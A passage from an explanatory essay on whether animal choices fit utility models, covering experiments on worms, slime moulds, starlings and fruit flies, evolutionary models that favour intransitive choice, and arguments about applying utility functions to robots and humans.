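Each worm fed for 12 minutes at one of seven pairs of food densities, each corresponding to a different budget line. Some worms had spent the previous day on a plate with patches of both foods, while others had known only standard laboratory bacteria. Both groups spent more of their pumps on the better food as its relative density rose, and the worms that had experienced both foods preferred it more strongly at any given pair of densities. When the researchers made the better food dilute enough, worms spent most of their pumps on the worse one. Neither group's average choices violated GARP.

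The researchers then fitted a utility function that economists often use for human consumers, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

U = (β × q_H^ρ + (1 − β) × q_M^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here β is the weight on the better food, and ρ measures how easily one food can replace the other. At ρ = 1 the foods are perfect substitutes, and it is nearly always best to choose only one of them. At lower values of ρ, a mixture is better. The function fitted both groups closely, and training raised β and ρ.

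Katzen and colleagues take the close fit as new evidence that the CES function applies across species. It's less of a coincidence than it looks, though. An animal that maximises this function divides its pumps so that

f / (1 − f) = (β / (1 − β))^σ × (price of M / price of H)^(σ − 1), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

For ρ between 0 and 1, the plot of f against the logarithm of the price ratio is a rising S-shaped curve. The researchers had already fitted a curve of exactly this form to the worms' choices, without assuming any utility function. Any animal whose choices follow that curve is a CES consumer, so the good fit of the CES model follows from the good fit of the curve.

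Something similar applies to their result on demand. When they offered a single food at different densities, a 1% rise in its price, meaning a 1% fall in density, cut the amount eaten by about 2%. A worm that pumped at a constant rate whatever the density would still eat 1% less, because each pump would bring in fewer bacteria, so only the other half of the drop reflects a change in what the worm does.

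### How strict was the test?

A simulated worm that spent a random fraction of its pumps on each food passed the seven-line test 87% of the time. Choices on two budget lines can contradict each other only if the lines cross and each choice falls on the part of its line that lies below the other. With only seven lines, two of them close to one axis, a random chooser has few chances to contradict itself.

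A standard set of eleven budget lines, which economists first used with children, is a much stricter test. A random chooser passes it only 6% of the time. The researchers did not test worms on those lines, but used the fitted curves to predict what worms would choose, added noise, and found that the predicted choices passed at least 98% of the time. Since the S-shaped curve is the curve of a utility maximiser, its predictions could have failed only because of the noise. The researchers also joined the measured points with straight lines and got the same result. They acknowledge that the rising shape of the curve essentially guarantees this result.

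They also checked whether measurement error could have hidden a violation. They redrew the seven averages 100 million times within their margins of error and never found one. This shows that they measured the averages precisely enough, but the test was still easy to pass.

Another limit is that no worm made more than one of the seven choices. Twelve minutes was a compromise, because a worm that feeds for longer fills up and its preferences may change. The consistency was therefore found in averages over groups of 6 to 28 worms, and averages can be consistent even if no individual is. If every worm ignored the food and split its pumps at random, the average over enough worms would be close to half and half at every price. Always spending half the budget on each good satisfies GARP on any set of budget lines, because those choices maximise q_H × q_M. A large group of random worms would therefore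 pass the eleven-line test as well.

The real worms' choices shifted strongly with price, which shows they weren't choosing at random. That shift is better evidence of orderly behaviour than the GARP result. Seven fractions picked at random would come out in rising order about once in 5,000 tries.

### A head-bending rule that guarantees GARP

The shopper spent 75% of her money on oranges when they were expensive and 25% when they were cheap. Katzen and colleagues prove that a chooser with two goods can't violate GARP if it never spends a smaller share of its budget on a good when that good becomes relatively cheaper.

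1. Take two budget lines that cross, and let B be the one on which the better food is relatively cheaper. A worm that spent every pump on the better food would then get more of it on B than on A, so d_H is larger on B.
2. For the two choices to contradict each other, the one on A must contain more of the better food than the mixture where the lines cross, and the one on B must contain less. (The shopper's lines cross at two and two-thirds of each fruit. She bought three oranges on Monday and two on Tuesday.)
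3. The amount of the better food eaten is f × d_H. By the rule, f is at least as large on B as on A, and d_H is larger. So the worm eats more of the better food on B, and the contradiction can't arise.

Following the rule is sufficient for passing GARP, but it isn't necessary. Someone who buys left and right shoes separately and wants only pairs will spend a smaller share of their budget on left shoes when those get cheaper, yet their choices still satisfy GARP.

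A worm could satisfy GARP through a simple mechanism, without computing the utility of food mixtures or comparing them. It pumps at almost the same rate in both foods, so its choice depends on how long its head spends in each. Some of its sensory neurons can cut a head bend short, and the researchers suggest that others extend it. If the combined effect of these neurons rises steadily with the relative density of the better food, the head will spend more time in that food as its relative density increases, and the worm's choices will satisfy GARP.

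The researchers looked for a value signal by recording from AWC, one of twelve pairs of sensory neurons that respond to bacteria. Earlier work had shown that activating AWC shortens head bends. AWC responded strongly when the worse food replaced the better one, and more strongly in trained worms. But across the seven price ratios, its activity didn't track the utility of the chosen mixture, the worm's preference, the value of either food, or any of 15 related quantities. It peaked near the point where both foods were equally dense and density therefore couldn't indicate which was better. The researchers propose that AWC signals relative food quality.

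Some neurons in the primate orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, show a similar peak, and their activity represents the value of the juice the animal chose. AWC's activity showed no such relationship to value, so the researchers haven't found a counterpart to those neurons in the worm. A value signal could still exist in another neuron or be spread over several. The recordings also came from immobilised worms that weren't eating, and the food switched every two seconds.

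It is also unclear what the worms would be maximising. If they were maximising the total amount of food, they would have fed only from the denser stream. Maximising growth would lead to nearly the same choices, because worms grow at similar rates on the two foods (0.50 and 0.43 per day), so the denser food would give faster growth at every unequal pair of densities tested. The worms ate mixtures instead. They may benefit from variety, or from checking the other stream for something better. But they may also be unable to stop swinging their heads, in which case the fitted value of ρ partly reflects how they move rather than which food they prefer.

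### Three odours in a cycle

Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019) gave worms many more options in *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*. They put 100 to 200 worms in the middle of a dish with a different attractive chemical on each side, added a paralysing agent that kept each worm where it arrived, and counted the worms on each side. They used seven chemicals at several doses, plus a blank, which made 28 options and 378 pairings.

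Most of the results fit a utility model well. The researchers scored each option by how strongly it attracted worms when the alternative was a blank. In more than 85% of the pairings, the worms preferred the option with the higher score, so 27 scores predict most of several hundred other choices. Some of these were easy to predict, since 39 pairings offered a strong and a weaker dose of the same chemical.

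Cycles were rare. Of the 243 triples of different chemicals with clear enough data, about 3% were fully intransitive, compared with the 25% we'd expect from coin flips. But after adjusting the doses, the researchers found a cycle that appeared reliably over 14 days of experiments. Worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. This shows that no single ranking describes these worms, though it doesn't show that cycles are common, because the researchers went looking for one.

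A cycle in group data can arise even if every individual is consistent. Suppose a third of the worms rank three odours X, Y, Z, another third Y, Z, X, and the rest Z, X, Y. Two-thirds then prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X. This is Condorcet's voting paradox. To rule out this explanation, Iwanir and colleagues retested the minority of worms that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl. Worms with a stable preference for trimethylthiazole should have chosen it again, but most went to diacetyl.

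The explanation was interference between smells. When the researchers filled a dish with a weak background of diacetyl, trimethylthiazole attracted fewer worms, and with a moderate background it repelled them. A background of trimethylthiazole had no such effect on diacetyl. So when both smells are in the same dish, diacetyl makes trimethylthiazole less attractive without becoming less attractive itself. Worms can therefore choose trimethylthiazole over isoamyl alcohol, and isoamyl alcohol over diacetyl, but still choose diacetyl over trimethylthiazole.

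The researchers traced much of the effect to AWA, a pair of sensory neurons that responds to both diacetyl and trimethylthiazole. Diacetyl in the background weakened AWA's response to trimethylthiazole. It also made normal worms avoid trimethylthiazole, but mutants without the diacetyl receptor on AWA still approached it. The mutant experiment adds evidence from an intervention to the evidence from recordings, though the researchers ran it with a background odour and not on the full cycle.

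The researchers used the same interference to design a violation of IIA. With a blank as the third option, about twice as many worms went to isoamyl alcohol as to diacetyl. When trimethylthiazole replaced the blank, this ratio reversed, although only about 10% of the worms chose trimethylthiazole. Diacetyl's share of all the worms also rose to more than half. This violates an even weaker condition, regularity, which requires only that adding an option not make an existing one more popular.

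### When a third odour shares a neuron

In *Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization*, Cohen, Teichman and colleagues (2019) worked out which third odours disrupt a worm's choice between two others. One of the worm's two AWC neurons detects butanone and acetone, the other detects pentanedione, and both detect benzaldehyde. The AWA neurons detect other odours. The researchers could therefore choose a third odour by which neurons it would stimulate.

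In most combinations the worms satisfied IIA, and raising the dose of the third odour did not change their preference between the other two. They violated IIA when the third odour acted on a neuron that detected the preferred odour but not on those that detected the alternative. For example, worms preferred benzaldehyde to pyrazine, but adding butanone weakened that preference.

Their explanation is normalisation, a common process in nervous systems that divides a neuron's response to one input by a measure of the other activity around it. A simplified example with made-up numbers shows why the overlap matters. Suppose the response to an odour is its strength divided by 1 plus the strength of any third odour that reaches the same neuron. The favourite has a strength of 6, its rival 4 and the third odour 1.

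| Where the third odour acts | Response to favourite | Response to rival |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 6 | 4 |
| On the neurons for both | 6 / 2 = 3 | 4 / 2 = 2 |
| On the favourite's neuron only | 6 / 2 = 3 | 4 |

In the first two rows the ratio is 3 to 2, so the worm satisfies IIA. In the last row, the preference reverses.

A defender of the utility model could reply that benzaldehyde in a dish that smells of butanone is a different outcome from benzaldehyde alone, just as taking the last apple is different from taking one of two. The blend might be a sign of something bad in the wild. Cohen and colleagues tested this by offering worms the two odours mixed in one spot. The worms liked the mixture more than benzaldehyde alone, by about as much as we'd expect from adding the two attractions. So the reversal doesn't seem to come from an unpleasant blend. The defender could still give benzaldehyde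 a separate utility for every set of odours, but that would fit the data without predicting anything about a new set.

They also tested the explanation on other odours and on mutants. Preferences also reversed when they replaced butanone with acetone, which acts on the same neuron, or benzaldehyde with isoamyl alcohol, which both AWC neurons detect. In mutants with two copies of the butanone-detecting neuron, a smaller dose of the third odour was enough to reverse the preference. Worms that couldn't make normal amounts of dopamine remained as consistent as others in the trials where normal worms satisfied IIA, although Katzen and colleagues found that worms with the same defect didn't learn to favour the better food. A worm can apparently be consistent about which smells it prefers even if it can't learn which food is better.

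### Slime moulds and oatmeal

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant cell that creeps towards food by sending out a network of tubes. In 2011 Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman of the University of Sydney tested whether its choices were transitive and satisfied IIA. They starved some moulds and fed others. For each trial they cut a fragment from a mould, since every fragment becomes a new individual. Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* reports that they offered six options, made up of oatmeal at three concentrations, each in the light or in the dark. Light harms the mould, so food in the light has a drawback.

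In the tests with two options, fed moulds chose the richest oatmeal in the dark most often and the poorest in the light least often. Starved moulds had similar preferences but tolerated light more readily when the oatmeal was rich. Katzen and colleagues cite the experiment as an example of transitive choice.

Adding a third option changed how slime moulds chose between the first two. According to National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*, the moulds initially chose 3% oatmeal in the dark and 5% oatmeal in bright light equally often. Latty and Beekman then added 1% oatmeal in the dark, which is plainly worse than the 3% version. Hardly any moulds chose it, but about 80% now chose the 3% oatmeal and about 20% chose the 5%. *Slime molds and the independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2018), a post on an economics blog, also describes an even split at the start,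 but Scientific American reports that the starved moulds already preferred one of the two foods before the third made it more popular. In both versions the relative preference changed, so the moulds violated IIA. If the split was even at first, they also violated regularity.

Latty and Beekman explain this by proposing that the mould compares options with each other and gives none of them a fixed value. Other experiments also suggest comparison. In *Decision-making without a brain*, Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016) gave the mould a version of the two-armed bandit, a standard problem in which the chooser must learn from repeated samples which of two options gives the better reward, and found that it compares the options' relative quality. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of slime-mould cognition, describes an experiment in which the mould could connect two foods by a short or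 a long route. It chose the short one, and seemed to respond to the ratio of the two lengths rather than their difference. Sensitivity to ratios is compatible with a fixed utility function, because a utility that depends on the logarithm of length has the same property. The change after adding the 1% oatmeal is much harder to reconcile with a fixed utility function.

A different explanation needs no comparison of values at all. Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011), in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, start from the way the mould moves. Its parts pulse faster near food, fluid flows that way, and the flow thickens the tubes, which then carry more fluid. They model the commitment c to each option i as

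rate of change of cᵢ = φ × Fᵢ − ν × cᵢ

where φ is the strength of the feedback, ν is the rate at which commitment fades, and Fᵢ is the share of new commitment that goes to option i. This share depends on the quality of all the options and on the commitment each already has, and it grows faster than in proportion. For example, if two equally good tubes carry 60% and 40% of the flow and growth follows the square of the flow, the larger tube gets 36/(36 + 16), or 69%, of the new growth.

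When the feedback is weak, the system always settles with a small majority on the best option. When it's strong, nearly all of the system ends up on one option, but which one depends on the early lead, so it can settle on a worse food. The best decisions come near the threshold between weak and strong feedback. With three options, only 36% of commitment went to the best option and 32% to each of the others under one setting of the model, while 96% went to the best under another. The threshold also rises with the number of options. A mould with a fixed feedback strength will therefore behave differently when a third food appears, even if it values the first two the same as before.

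Their model doesn't fully account for the oatmeal result. If the 3% dark and 5% lit foods were exactly equal in quality, the equations would favour neither, however many options we added. But an even split doesn't have to mean equal quality. When feedback is strong, whichever food gets an early lead keeps it, so a slightly better food may win only a little more than half the time. A third option raises the threshold and can bring the mould closer to the point where quality decides the outcome. On this account, the mould already slightly preferred the 3% dark oatmeal, but the two-option test failed to show it.

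The feedback model could also explain a difference between species. *Temnothorax* ants choose a new nest by leading nestmates to it one at a time, which is a much weaker form of feedback, and in some experiments their colonies satisfied IIA. Two species are weak evidence, and Nicolis and colleagues ran no new experiments on slime moulds. But the explanation could be tested by changing how strongly flow thickens the tubes, which should change how much a third food affects the choice between the other two.

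### From choices to mechanism

The worms that passed GARP had only two foods to choose from, so the experiment could not reveal a cycle among three foods or the effect of a third option. The guarantee from the head-bending rule also applies only to two goods. With three goods, a chain of choices can violate GARP even if no two of them contradict each other. So the GARP result doesn't contradict the odour experiments, but it gives little reason to expect that worms would still choose consistently if offered a third kind of bacteria.

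The utility model is a useful summary where it applies. Two fitted numbers describe how worms divide their pumps at seven price ratios, and one score per odour predicts most choices between pairs of odours. Where the model doesn't apply, knowing how the worm's neurons are wired is more useful. A ranking of odours gives no reason to expect that acetone will disturb a choice between benzaldehyde and pyrazine, or that the choice will be easier to disturb in a mutant with a duplicated neuron. Cohen and colleagues could predict both effects from knowing which neuron detects which odour.

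A worm may pass GARP using only a rule for bending its head further towards denser food. One that violates IIA may well have neurons that encode how attractive each odour is, since the normalisation model includes such signals and attributes the violation to how they are scaled. Slime moulds don't have neurons, and according to *Thoughts from the forest floor*, simple movement towards or away from a stimulus is enough for most of their choices between foods that differ in one respect. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows that an animal can violate both transitivity and IIA while maximising its rate of food gain.

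## Why can natural selection produce choices that break the axioms?

Biologists who study how animals feed usually expect them to behave like maximisers, because an animal that wastes food or time should leave fewer descendants than one that doesn't. What should matter in the end is fitness, but nobody can count a bird's descendants during an experiment, so researchers use a proxy. A common one is the long-term rate of energy gain, which Bateson and Kacelnik (1996) write as

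rate = (G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₙ) / (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ)

where G is the energy from each food item and T is the time it takes to get it.

Bateson et al. (2002) describe the assumption that an option has the same value whatever else is available, because its effect on fitness shouldn't depend on the alternatives. An animal that valued foods this way would have a fixed ranking of them, and its choices would satisfy transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

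But the rate measures a whole way of foraging, not single choices. The way of foraging with the highest rate may not follow a fixed ranking of foods if taking one item changes what the animal can get next, or if an item's value depends on how hungry the animal is.

### Foods that come and go

The cycle that Iwanir and colleagues found in worms came from interference between smells, but John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston showed that a cycle can also be the best way to feed. Their model in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* describes an animal that chooses between types of prey to maximise its long-term rate of energy gain. According to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, the model requires that the options present now indicate which ones are likely to be available soon, and that at least one option takes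 a different amount of time to handle from the others.

In the model, each option has some chance of appearing or disappearing. A simplified example, with made-up numbers and fixed times instead of chances, shows how the cycle arises. An animal grazes on poor food that gives it 1 unit of energy a minute. Every ten minutes, two better foods appear beside it. The animal finishes whatever it starts eating, and any food it leaves alone soon disappears.

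| Food | Energy | Minutes to eat | Minutes until it vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 1 |

We can compare the options by how much energy the animal has gained after four minutes.

- A or B: if it eats A, B vanishes and it grazes for the other two minutes, which gives 8 + 2 = 10. If it eats B, A vanishes, which gives 9. It should take A.
- B or C: eating B gives 9. Eating C gives 5 + 2 = 7, because B has gone by the time it finishes. It should take B.
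- A or C: eating A gives 8 + 2 = 10. If it eats C first, A is still there afterwards, which gives 5 + 8 = 13. It should take C.

So the animal takes A over B, B over C, and C over A. Because it grazes for the remaining six minutes whatever it chose, these choices also give it the highest long-run rate. An animal that stuck to one ranking of the three foods would get less to eat.

The cycle depends on B taking longer to eat. If B took only two minutes, A would still be there afterwards, and the animal should eat B before A. Its choices would then follow the ranking B, C, A.

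The same animal also violates IIA. When only B and C are present, it never starts with C. When A is also present, it should always start with C, because it can eat C and then A for a total of 13. Adding A makes the animal more likely to choose C, so it violates even regularity, which is a weaker condition than IIA.

This proves that a violation can be optimal, but not that any particular violation is. Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014) mentions honeybees, grey jays and hummingbirds as animals that violate IIA, and each case could have a different cause. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* points out that the violations in this model arise only when options may be unavailable later. An animal with the same habits would gain nothing from them in a laboratory where the options on offer carry no information about what comes next. Tanya Latty,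 who ran the slime-mould experiments, told Nature News that foraging animals rarely encounter all their options at once. They mostly have to decide whether to eat what they have found or keep looking, so a choice between two foods side by side may be unfamiliar to them.

### Prey that the hunter ignores

The animal's condition stays constant in the vanishing-food example, but Trimmer had also studied animals whose condition changes, using two models of a predator choosing which herd to attack. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* cites these models as showing that violations of regularity can be optimal, and that an option can affect a decision even if the animal never chooses it.

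For example, again with made-up numbers, a hunter has two hunts left before nightfall and will starve if both fail. Avoiding starvation matters more to it than any difference in the size of its meals. A hunt for large prey has a 50% chance of bringing in 4 units of food, and a hunt for medium prey has a 90% chance of bringing in 1 unit.

If those are the only two herds, the hunter should start with the medium prey. It then starves only if it misses twice, a chance of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If it started with the large prey and fell back on the medium prey after a miss, its chance of starving would be 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%.

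Suppose the hunter can also hunt tiny, slow animals that it always catches, each worth 0.1 units. It can't starve as long as it turns to them after a miss, so it can safely try for more food on its first hunt. If it hunts large prey second whenever it has already eaten, it gets 3.05 units on average by starting with large prey, 2.71 by starting with medium prey and 2.1 by starting with tiny prey. Adding the tiny prey therefore switches its first choice from medium to large prey, although it would never hunt the tiny prey first.

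### Do decoys change a starling's mind, or its appetite?

Psychologists often test IIA in people by adding a decoy, an option that is plainly worse than one already on offer. They can describe the options to people, but an animal has to learn about a decoy by using it, which may change how well fed the animal is. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, tested whether differences in how well fed the birds were could explain apparent decoy effects in European starlings.

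The birds chose between a large meal after a long delay and a small meal after a short one. Both gave 0.5 units of food per second of delay, and the two decoys gave 0.25. But the birds also had to wait 60 seconds between trials, which favours large meals. For example, 5 units after 10 seconds and 2 units after 4 seconds both give 0.5 units per second of delay, but if we include the 60-second wait, they give about 0.07 and 0.03 units per second. For the same reason, birds that trained with one of the decoys ate more over a session than birds that trained with the other.

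The researchers first left out the decoys and gave the birds extra food to mimic the difference in intake. The birds preferred the large meal more strongly when they had eaten less, so hunger alone could shift the preference.

Then they trained two groups of six birds with the decoys. In one group they let intake vary, and the preference for the large meal tended to be stronger with the decoy that left the birds hungrier, though the result fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). In the other group they made up the difference in intake with extra food and found no effect of the training decoy (p = 0.68), though six birds are too few to rule out a small one. The change within sessions is more convincing. As the gap in intake grew from trial to trial, so did the gap in preference (p = 0.006), but only in the birds whose intake could vary.

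A person who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner and ice cream to lamb afterwards isn't inconsistent, and Schuck-Paim and colleagues argue that the same is true of the starlings. A test of consistency must keep the animal's state constant. Hunger may also affect how consistent an animal is. In *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, a monkey, Ada, made cyclic choices between foods when she was sated.

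Later experiments had starlings choose between equal options. In *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2013) taught birds that two signals each led to food after 10 seconds. The birds learned one signal in sessions where the other option took 5 seconds, and the second in sessions where the other option took 20. Given a choice between the two 10-second signals, they preferred the one they had learned alongside the slower option. According to *Testing cognitive models of decision-making*, a review of the starling studies, the birds' behaviour showed that they expected the food at the right time, so they hadn't misremembered the delays. A utility function over food and delay can't explain this preference, because both signals offer the same food after the same delay. The function would also need to include which alternative was available when the bird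 learned each signal.

### Giving up food for useless information

Starlings can also choose very consistently and still miss most of the food they could have had. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, offered them two options that each either gave food after 10 seconds or didn't. One gave food half the time, with no advance signal of the result. The other gave food only 20% of the time, but a signal immediately showed whether it was coming. The birds couldn't use this information, because they had to wait 10 seconds either way. They still chose the informative option 99.9% of the time. They kept choosing it when its chance of giving food fell to 10%, and so missed 80% of the food they could have had.

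The birds understood the signals. When they chose directly between a signal for guaranteed food and one for a 50% chance of food, they chose the guaranteed food more than 80% of the time.

The researchers explain the choice by pointing to the wild, where a predator gives up a chase once it knows that the prey will escape. Suppose each full chase takes 10 seconds. In ten informative chases, the predator abandons eight at once and catches the other two in 20 seconds, or one every 10 seconds. In ten uninformative chases, it catches five in 100 seconds, or one every 20 seconds. Information can therefore make hunting more productive even when the chance of success is much lower. In the laboratory, a starling has to wait even when it knows no food is coming, but it will make the same choice if it ignores that waiting time.

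If this explanation is right, the preference should disappear when the signal comes just before the outcome, because there is no time left to save. The researchers tested this too, and the late signal didn't produce the preference.

### Fruit flies in a line

Selection can also produce choices that fit a ranking very well. *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments in which male flies chose between two females at a time from ten inbred lines. Females within a line are genetically identical, so the researchers could repeat each of the 45 pairings with fresh flies. In the main experiment, choices were transitive in 95% of triples of lines, compared with the 75% expected from random choice. For males from an unrelated strain, the figure was 99%. Males that couldn't see the females, or couldn't detect certain chemicals on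 them, were just as consistent, but males with both handicaps rarely mated.

Each male chose only once, so the ranking describes the population, not individual males. It also partly reflects the females, some of whom were more willing to mate than others. Correcting for this statistically reduced the share of transitive triples to 88%. In a separate test with decapitated females, which couldn't respond, males tended to favour the more attractive line in four of five pairings.

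The evidence that these choices are adaptive is weaker than the evidence that they are transitive. The lines that males preferred produced more offspring on average only when the researchers excluded one very fertile but unattractive line from the analysis. The link between male preference and offspring number disappeared when they corrected for females' willingness to mate.

### When does redescription explain anything?

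We can make the animal in the vanishing-food example consistent by treating four-minute sequences as the outcomes. It then has a single ranking: C then A (13), A then grazing (10), B (9), C then grazing (7). The cycle appears only if we record its choices as "A", "B" and "C". The economist Herbert Gintis told Nature News that the choices seem to violate transitivity or IIA only because there are really more than three of them. *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives*, a 2014 forum post, argues similarly that preferring A to B when more B is likely to turn up later doesn't mean preferring A to B in all circumstances.

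Gintis is right, but any behaviour fits some utility function if we redescribe the options enough. *Intransitive Choices* (1996) notes the argument that redefining the options could remove many violations of transitivity, and responds by modelling the context of a choice explicitly. Such a model is informative only if we can say how context affects the choice before we see it.

In the example, if A vanished after one minute instead of three, eating C first would give 7 instead of 13. The animal should then take A over C, and the cycle should disappear. Someone who had given "A when C is present" a low utility just to fit the original choices would have no reason to expect this. Latty suggested to Nature News that researchers could run a similar experiment by training animals on foods with different chances of disappearing and reappearing.

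The starling studies are an example of a successful redescription. Schuck-Paim and colleagues identified food intake as the hidden variable, varied it without decoys, and then held it constant with decoys present. If the decoy effect had clearly persisted in birds with equal intake, hunger could not have explained it. A researcher who then proposed another internal state, with no way to measure or manipulate it, would only be protecting the model from refutation.

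Even a good redescription makes the model harder to use. An observer who knows that an animal chooses oranges over bananas and bananas over apples can no longer predict whether it will choose an orange or an apple. The observer also needs to know how long each fruit takes to eat and how likely it is to be there afterwards.

### Is fitness an organism's utility?

Alan Grafen, a biologist at Oxford, has tried to give a mathematical basis to the idea that organisms are maximising agents. His "formal Darwinism" project connects the equations for changes in gene frequencies with an optimisation problem, in which each organism picks the available strategy with the highest inclusive fitness. Roughly, if every organism has solved its problem, selection has nothing left to change. The converse holds if it is also true that no available alternative could spread.

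In Grafen's scheme, utilities belong to strategies, so the animal that cycles between A, B and C still counts as a utility-maximising agent. Its strategy, which includes the cycle, brings in more food than any other.

These results don't guarantee that a population ever reaches the optimum. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects people against malaria, but two copies cause a serious disease. Where malaria is common, people with one copy are the fittest, but selection can't give everyone exactly one copy because, on average, a quarter of the children of two such parents inherit two copies and another quarter inherit none.

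In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha argues that treating an organism as an agent can be justified if it has "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal. Some genes break this unity by getting into more than half of an animal's sperm while making the animal less fertile. Parts of the organism then work against each other, and it is no longer clear whose fitness its behaviour should maximise.

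Fitness may not form a single scale either. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* compared bacterial strains in threes. If each strain had a fixed fitness, we could predict how two strains compare from the third's advantage over each. In several combinations this prediction failed, with discrepancies typically around 20%. How well a strain does depends on which others are present and how common they are.

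Natural selection can favour different choices between the same options, depending on whether animals share their luck. Suppose a cautious type of animal always leaves 1.5 offspring, while a risky type leaves 3 in wet years and 0.5 in dry ones. If wet and dry years are equally common, the risky type averages 1.75. But over one wet year and one dry year, the risky lineage grows by a factor of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and the cautious one by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so the cautious type takes over. Now suppose each risky animal has good or bad luck independently of the others. In a large population, about half of them do well every year, so the risky lineage grows by a factor of about 1.75 a year and outgrows the cautious one. Each animal faces the same lottery over its own offspring in both cases, but selection favours refusing it in the first and accepting it in the second, so no utility function over an animal's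 own number of offspring can produce both choices.

### Selection and the taste for risk

In *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*, Wu and Pulcu (2026) simulated how selection might shape attitudes to risk. Their agents chose between two gambles at a time and reproduced in proportion to the rewards they collected. Each agent valued a reward by raising it to a power. A power of 1 makes the agent neutral towards risk, and a higher power makes it risk-seeking. Some agents also distorted probabilities, and all of them made mistakes, more often when the two gambles seemed close in value.

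The researchers first tested 15 strategies in 10,000 changing environments. When agents chose precisely, the neutral strategy with undistorted probabilities came to dominate. When they chose more randomly, a risk-seeking strategy with undistorted probabilities did best. The other 13 died out. The researchers then put 1,000 randomly generated strategies into each environment, and the winners tended to be risk-seeking.

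This may seem odd, because fitness in the simulation depended on the rewards themselves, so an agent whose utility equalled its fitness would be risk-neutral. Wu and Pulcu found that the winners did well because they followed differences in expected value more precisely and so made fewer poor choices. Raising rewards to a power above 1 can help because it stretches the differences between them. For example, raising 30 and 40 to the power of 1.5 gives about 164 and 253, so an error-prone agent is less likely to confuse them.

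Apart from its random mistakes, a risk-seeking agent with undistorted probabilities still maximises expected utility, but its utility differs from its fitness. The exaggerated utility partly makes up for imprecise choices. In the simulation, rewards simply added up and no agent could starve after a run of bad luck. The same taste for risk could kill a hunter with two chances left to eat before nightfall.

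## Does one scale of value survive rich stimuli and human choice?

A utility function ranks outcomes, so someone must first sort the world into outcomes. In the experiments on worms, starlings and fruit flies, the researchers defined the options, such as a dish offering "diacetyl" or "isoamyl alcohol", and the animals' choices supplied the ranking. Critics of utility models object that much of an organism's behaviour depends on how the organism itself sorts the world, which includes what it notices, what it takes a thing to be, and how both change with its surroundings.

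A utility model only has to predict which option a monkey goes to, so it can give a fig and a pool of water the same utility of 0.6 without serious problems, even though the monkey bites one and drinks the other. People sometimes object that a single number throws away detail, and this objection is much stronger if the way the monkey classifies an object depends on the situation. The same fig might look like food in one place and like bait in another, and the monkey might overlook it in a third. Someone who knows how the monkey ranks food and bait would then also need a theory of how it sees figs to predict what it will do, and the predictions may depend mostly on that theory.

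### A robot that shoots at blue

*The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), a blog post by Scott Alexander, describes a robot that rolls forward, sweeps its camera around, and fires a laser at anything whose blue reading passes a threshold. Anyone watching would conclude that it wants to rid the world of blue things. But in a room where a grey projector casts a blue hologram, the robot shoots the hologram every time it enters and never shoots the projector. If someone fits a colour-inverting lens to its camera, it starts shooting yellow things and makes no attempt to remove the lens. It behaves the same way even when given a human-level intelligence that understands holograms but has no control over the laser.

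Alexander concludes that the robot executes a behaviour and doesn't maximise anything. We could add an exception for holograms to the utility function, but he regards this as overfitting. Changing what the function depends on doesn't solve the problem either. A robot minimising blue in the world would destroy the projector, while one minimising blue in its camera image could blind its camera. The only function that fits rewards firing whenever the blue reading is high, which restates the robot's program.

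One commenter replaces the robot with a planner that fires the same shots. The planner represents the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour, and ranks grids with less blue higher. It does maximise a utility function, but the function ranks only grids, and the world isn't a grid. So it's unclear, even to someone who can read the code, what the planner would maximise if it represented the world more accurately.

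Alexander made the robot simple, so we can't tell from his story whether people resemble it. Unlike the robot, people can learn new ways to reach the same goals. In the 1890s the psychologist George Stratton wore lenses that turned his view upside down. He still wanted to reach the same things, and he learned new movements for reaching them. Within about a week he could get around fairly well.

Indiana University's *We do not have a decider in our brain* (2026) reports a related argument by the cognitive neuroscientist James, who models human decision-making on a robot that follows walls using a few simple sensory and motor modules. James compares talk of decisions to the statement that a university "took certain actions" during a protest, which leaves out the meetings and phone calls. This is a good reason not to assume that part of the brain compares utilities, but it doesn't count against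 an as-if model.

### Choosing takes time

The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that utility theories leave out time. *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, a forum post, quotes his complaints that the theories don't explain the motives that give an outcome its utility, and can't explain why preferences change because they treat utilities as fixed. He also complained that they don't account for deliberation, including how the time people spend on a choice relates to what they choose. Van Gelder preferred to compare the mind to the governor on a steam engine, a pair of weights that swing outward as the engine speeds up and thereby close the steam valve. The governor keeps the speed steady without first measuring it and calculating a correction.

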